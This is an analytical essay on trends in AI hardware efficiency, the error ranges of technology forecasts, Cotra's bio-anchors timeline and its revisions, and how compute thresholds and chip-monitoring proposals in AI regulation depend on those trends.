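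Jacob Cannell argued the opposite in a 2022 essay, *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know*. In his view, one signal at a synapse does the work of many digital switches, and the brain uses most of its energy to send signals over distances, which he thinks also requires a minimum amount of energy. Biological evidence supports his claim that most of the energy goes to sending signals. William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated in 2021 that communication takes 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex.

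The weak point in Cannell's argument is the claim that sending a signal a given distance takes a minimum amount of energy. A 2023 reply on the forum LessWrong, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputed that thermodynamics sets such a minimum. A good cable or optical fibre can carry a signal a long way with little loss, so the minimum seems to come from how nerve fibres work. The critics have the better argument about physics, though Cannell may still be right about machines that resemble the brain.

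Both sides of the dispute accept that 20 watts is enough to do the brain's work. They disagree about whether a machine could do it on much less, so the dispute matters less for AI on small hardware than it may seem to.

The brain also learns on very little energy. At 20 watts, it uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, while training a model like GPT-4 on H100s would take 1.9 gigawatt-hours, about 540 times as much. By the age of 20, a person has heard or read perhaps a few hundred million words, while Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. So a far better way of learning from text must exist. But the brain's starting design evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much of it developers would have to rediscover. Engineers have built chips that copy some of the brain's features, but these chips have nothing like its abilities.

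The human brain is a good reason to reject any claim that human-level ability must take megawatts. But it offers no evidence about how quickly researchers will find the right software, which determines when AI could reach that ability with less power. Similarly, birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, but an observer in 1500 could not have used them to predict that people would build an aeroplane in 1903.

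## How should AI forecasts use hardware trends?

Researchers have measured how wrong trend forecasts tend to be by applying them to the past costs of dozens of technologies.

### Forecasting the past

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. They used these data to test six forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means choosing a past year, fitting a rule only to earlier data, and comparing the forecast with what came next.

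One rule was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft production, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined time and production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that the group left it out of the final comparison.

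The two laws performed nearly equally well because production grew exponentially in almost every industry, and they make the same forecast when it does. Their forecasts differ when the growth rate changes. If it halves, Wright's law predicts half the yearly improvement, while Moore's law predicts the same improvement as before. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

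To use Wright's law, a forecaster must also decide what counts as production. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, shows that forecasts can differ greatly at the same learning rate, depending on whether experience carries over between regions and designs. For AI chips, a forecaster could count every chip ever made or only recent GPUs. GPU production has doubled many more times in the past decade than production of all chips, so this choice greatly affects the forecast.

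### How the error grows

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how large forecast errors should be by treating progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock, starting from the previous year's level. A year of unusually slow progress therefore raises the expected cost in every later year, whereas a forecast based on a straight trend line would have the cost return to the line.

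Their formula for the error is short:

Variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. Accumulated shocks contribute the τ term, and error in the estimated trend contributes the τ²/m term. Error in the trend contributes more when the forecast covers more years than the record.

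Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on only five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Years of faster or slower progress tend to cluster, and the formula fit the data after a correction for this. Using longer records also reduced the errors about as much as expected.

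Suppose that chip efficiency has grown by 40 percent a year for 15 years. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 1.4^10, or about 29. For K, we can borrow the 0.24 that Farmer and Lafond measured for the cost of transistors:

- 10 + 10²/15 = 16.7
- The standard deviation is 0.24 × √16.7 = 0.98, in natural logarithms.
- The 95 percent range extends 1.96 × 0.98 = 1.92 either way, which is a factor of e^1.92, or 6.8.
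- The gain is therefore between 29/6.8 and 29 × 6.8, or about 4 to 200 times.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range | 95% range, corrected for runs of good and bad years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 times | 1.6 to 18 | 1.1 to 26 |
| 10 | 29 times | 4 to 200 | 2 to 380 |
| 20 | 840 times | 34 to 21,000 | 11 to 64,000 |

The K value is the weakest part of this example because it describes costs, which also rise and fall with shortages and gluts. With a K of 0.1, the ten-year range would narrow to between 13 and 64 times. But Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile, and their fitted line gives a K of 0.28 for a technology that improves by 40 percent a year.

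A short record increases the forecast error further. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* measures 49 percent annual growth in performance per dollar from 2023, but this rate rests on only about three yearly changes. When forecasters also have to estimate K from the same data, Farmer and Lafond multiply the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes. With three changes, this factor is infinite. Quarterly figures help less than their larger number suggests, because most of the gain came from a single new generation of chips.

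### From a server room to a desktop

Over 20 years, efficiency grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every 2 years and about 170-fold if it doubles every 2.7 years. Both figures are well inside the 20-year range in the table, so past data can't rule out either.

The 10,000 H100s in the GPT-4 example draw 7 megawatts. After 20 years, the same computation would need 7 kilowatts with the shorter doubling time and 41 kilowatts with the longer one. The uncorrected range gives anywhere from 340 watts, which a desktop computer can draw, to about 200 kilowatts, enough for a small server room.

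Even this range leaves out some important possibilities. The measured errors include past breaks in trends, but Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. A forecaster can't do that, because nobody knows in advance which technologies will stop improving. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though few of their records were long enough to test this.

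Past data also contain no information about physical limits. If conventional chips can become only about 200 times as efficient as the H100, efficiency that doubles every two years would reach that limit within 16 years, and reaching the upper half of the 20-year range would require another technology. Farmer and Lafond made the same argument about coal-fired electricity. Fuel makes up about 40 percent of its cost, and power plants are already efficient enough that even a very large improvement would only halve the fuel they need.

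Growth rates can also change without a switch in technology, as they did under Moore's law. *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that such progress can follow an S-curve, in which growth slows as a technology matures.

A forecaster therefore has to judge how likely a new regime is. Suppose someone assigns a 70 percent chance to the 2.7-year doubling time, 20 percent to growth of only 5 percent a year, and 10 percent to a new technology that adds another factor of 100. The gains over 20 years would be factors of about 170, 2.7 and 17,000, respectively. The median is 170, but the average is about 1,800, almost all of it from the 10 percent chance of a new technology. Two people who agree on every probability could give forecasts about ten times apart if one reports the median and the other the average.

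Experts may not be much help in choosing the probabilities. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites evidence that trend models have predicted the cost of energy technologies better than experts have. Experts were better at judging a technology's complexity, which helps to predict how fast its cost will fall.

### Ajeya Cotra's price forecast

The best-known AI forecast to rely on hardware prices is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She asked when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did). She used the brain to estimate how much computation that would take. Her central estimates ranged from about 10^28 FLOP, based on one human childhood, to 10^41, based on the whole evolution of nervous systems.

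Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises her other assumptions. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Spending on a single training run would grow to at most 1 percent of the largest economy's output. The result was a 47 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2050.

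Cotra's price trend has held up well. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, a dollar buys 32 percent more each year, which is close to the measured rates for chips at a fixed precision. Her starting point was less accurate. In 2020 she expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and two years later she raised that to 3.8 × 10^18. At the October 2025 rent of $1.70 an hour, an H100 running at half speed delivers about 10^18 FLOP per dollar. She thought that big companies pay a half to a third of the market price, which would raise the figure to 2 to 3 × 10^18. By that measure, her first estimate was five to eight times too low and her second was slightly too high.

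Her ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar is more doubtful. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, and a conventional chip at its estimated limit would perform about 10^22 16-bit FLOP with that energy. Even if the chips were free, the price of electricity would limit a dollar to about 1% of that ceiling. Her trend doesn't reach 10^22 until about 2061, so this hardly affects the 2050 date. But her probabilities for the late 21st century depend on much cheaper electricity, much lower precision or a new kind of hardware. Hadshar quotes her as calling the hardware forecasts the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken" and trusting them only until about 2040.

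The most important mistake in Ajeya Cotra's forecast was about algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she was close on both spending and the price of computation, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year when they actually improved threefold a year. A later version of her model, by Tom Davidson, gave a median date of 2043. With updated figures for computation and algorithms, it gives 2030. So the date was off by more than a decade even though the hardware forecast was good.

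### Changing only the hardware assumption

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* tries different assumptions in Cotra's model, taken from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. The table shows the superforecasters' median forecasts beside Cotra's.

| Assumption | Cotra | Superforecasters |
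| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Largest training run in the mid-2020s | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Computation required halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

By 2023, the price of computation was already outside the 90 percent confidence interval of the superforecasters' near-term forecasts. On one team, five of the eight forecasters had relied on old data, partly from an outdated Wikipedia article, so they predicted future prices higher than those already available.

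The 40-year difference in the result comes mostly from spending. A rough calculation isolates the effect of hardware. Between 2025 and 2050, computation becomes about 1,000 times cheaper if its price halves every 2.5 years, but only 69 times cheaper if it halves every 4.1 years, a 15-fold shortfall. By 2050, spending in Cotra's model has reached its cap and grows by only 3 percent a year. If algorithms halve the computation required every 2.5 years, affordable computation still grows by about 60 percent a year with the slower hardware trend. At that rate, making up the shortfall would take about six years, which moves the date from 2050 to 2056.

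A more pessimistic hardware assumption changes the forecast more. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that chip factories have also become exponentially more expensive. If that continued, by about 2080 they would cost as much as the whole world economy produces. If progress depends on these factories and their share of the economy has to stay constant, the doubling time for computation per dollar could stretch from 3.5 years to about 20. The same calculation then moves Cotra's date to about 2068. But the argument depends on most of the gains coming from better factories, whereas recent AI chips have gained more from lower precision and better design.

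### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts mostly look only a few years ahead, which makes hardware efficiency less important. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, multiplies three yearly gains to get about 40-fold growth a year: 4.5 times as much training computation, 3 times better algorithms, and another factor of 3 from improvements made after the main training. Chip efficiency is only part of the 4.5. If it contributes a factor of 1.4 and stopped improving, growth would still be 29-fold a year, provided spending rose as planned. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about the 4.5 itself, which has a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 11.8 for 2022 to 2024.

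*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) explicitly assumes that growth in AI systems' time horizons is proportional to growth in computation. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person.

For example, suppose time horizons double every seven months while training computation grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for leading language models. Gains of 49 percent a year in performance per dollar account for a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If those gains stopped, the doubling time would lengthen to 9.3 months. Five doublings, from one-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks, would take 47 months instead of 35. The delay grows with the number of doublings required, so a hardware slowdown would delay distant milestones most.

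Other assumptions can matter far more. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous forecast did, largely because it assumes AI will speed up research less before then. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one of the AI Futures model's 33 settings could move its date from 2028 to 2049. That setting controls whether each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last, and has nothing to do with chips.

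Hardware matters more in long forecasts because spending can't keep growing several times faster than the economy. In Cotra's model, cheaper chips provide nearly half the growth in effective computation once spending has reached its cap. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in computation to slow over time, which spreads the late part of its forecast over more years.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, treats gains in hardware efficiency as a result of research spending instead of assuming a fixed yearly rate. This fits the history of the exascale supercomputers, which depended partly on government funding. But this approach requires an estimate of how much progress a dollar of research produces, which is no easier to know than the trend.

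### Laws that count training operations

Some laws also depend on how much computation powerful AI requires. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. A 2025 California law sets its threshold for "frontier" models at 10^26 FLOP. Regulators like to use training computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

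Better chips make a training run of a given size cheaper. At March 2026 rental prices, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $65 million on H100s running at full speed. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 percent a year, the cost will fall to about $9 million in five years and $1.2 million in ten. A threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would then cover many small developers whose models are far from the most capable.

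Better software has the opposite effect, because it lets capable models stay under the threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If software makes training three times more efficient each year, a developer could reproduce that ability with 10^25 FLOP about two years later. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would take 15 months. If chips also got cheaper, the cost of training would drop from $65 million to $1 million in two to three years.

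Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown gave the main reply to this objection in 2023. Greater efficiency gives more people access to existing abilities, but it also lets the companies with the most hardware build something better. Those companies will usually discover a dangerous ability first, so a rule whose threshold covers only them still gives everyone else time to prepare before the ability spreads.

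The reply is sound as long as the leaders use the most computation, which became less certain in 2026. California's definition excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some of the most capable, because they stayed below its threshold. If training runs had grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, the largest would now take about 3 × 10^27 operations. Anthropic still owns or rents a huge amount of hardware, but it evidently does not need to use most of it on a single training run. A rule based on a company's total computing or research budget would be harder to avoid than one based on a single model.

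The European Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and can designate a model that falls below it. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027. Officials can therefore keep the thresholds up to date if they can find out how much efficiency has improved, but this is difficult while most companies keep their training figures secret.

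### Monitoring large groups of chips

Other proposals would monitor the hardware. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required owners to report any data centre cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. The order did not specify the numerical precision of those operations. With 16-bit numbers, about 100,000 H100s reach that speed, using about 70 megawatts. With 4-bit numbers, fewer than 3,000 Rubin GPUs could reach it using about 7 megawatts.

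Yonadav Shavit proposed a more thorough system in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. Developers would keep a record of each large training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the record. Governments would also track who owned the chips. The scheme relies on large training runs needing thousands of specialised chips, because inspectors then only have to examine a small sample.

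Stricter proposals are more sensitive to hardware efficiency. MIRI's 2025 draft of an international agreement to prevent superintelligence would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Those chips draw 11 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric ovens. If efficiency grows by 40 percent a year, the same computing power will need about 390 watts in ten years. The 95 percent range calculated above runs from about 2,700 watts, roughly the power of a kettle, to 57 watts, typical of a laptop. Inspectors can find a data centre by its power supply and cooling, but they could not find a laptop that way. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research that would make AI training more efficient.

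Monitoring could still work at the factories, since very few can make leading AI chips. It would not cover chips already sold, or ordinary computers that become powerful enough to matter.

Supporters of monitoring can also point out that small machines would remain far behind large ones. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, more than 90,000 times the limit in MIRI's draft. If a desktop could run one copy of a model, the data centre's owner could run a vast number. Monitoring the largest sites therefore covers most of the danger if it comes from whoever has the most AI workers, as in a contest between countries or an attempt to automate research. But if a single copy can do the damage, for example by helping someone design a biological weapon, the largest sites' lead only provides time to prepare defences.
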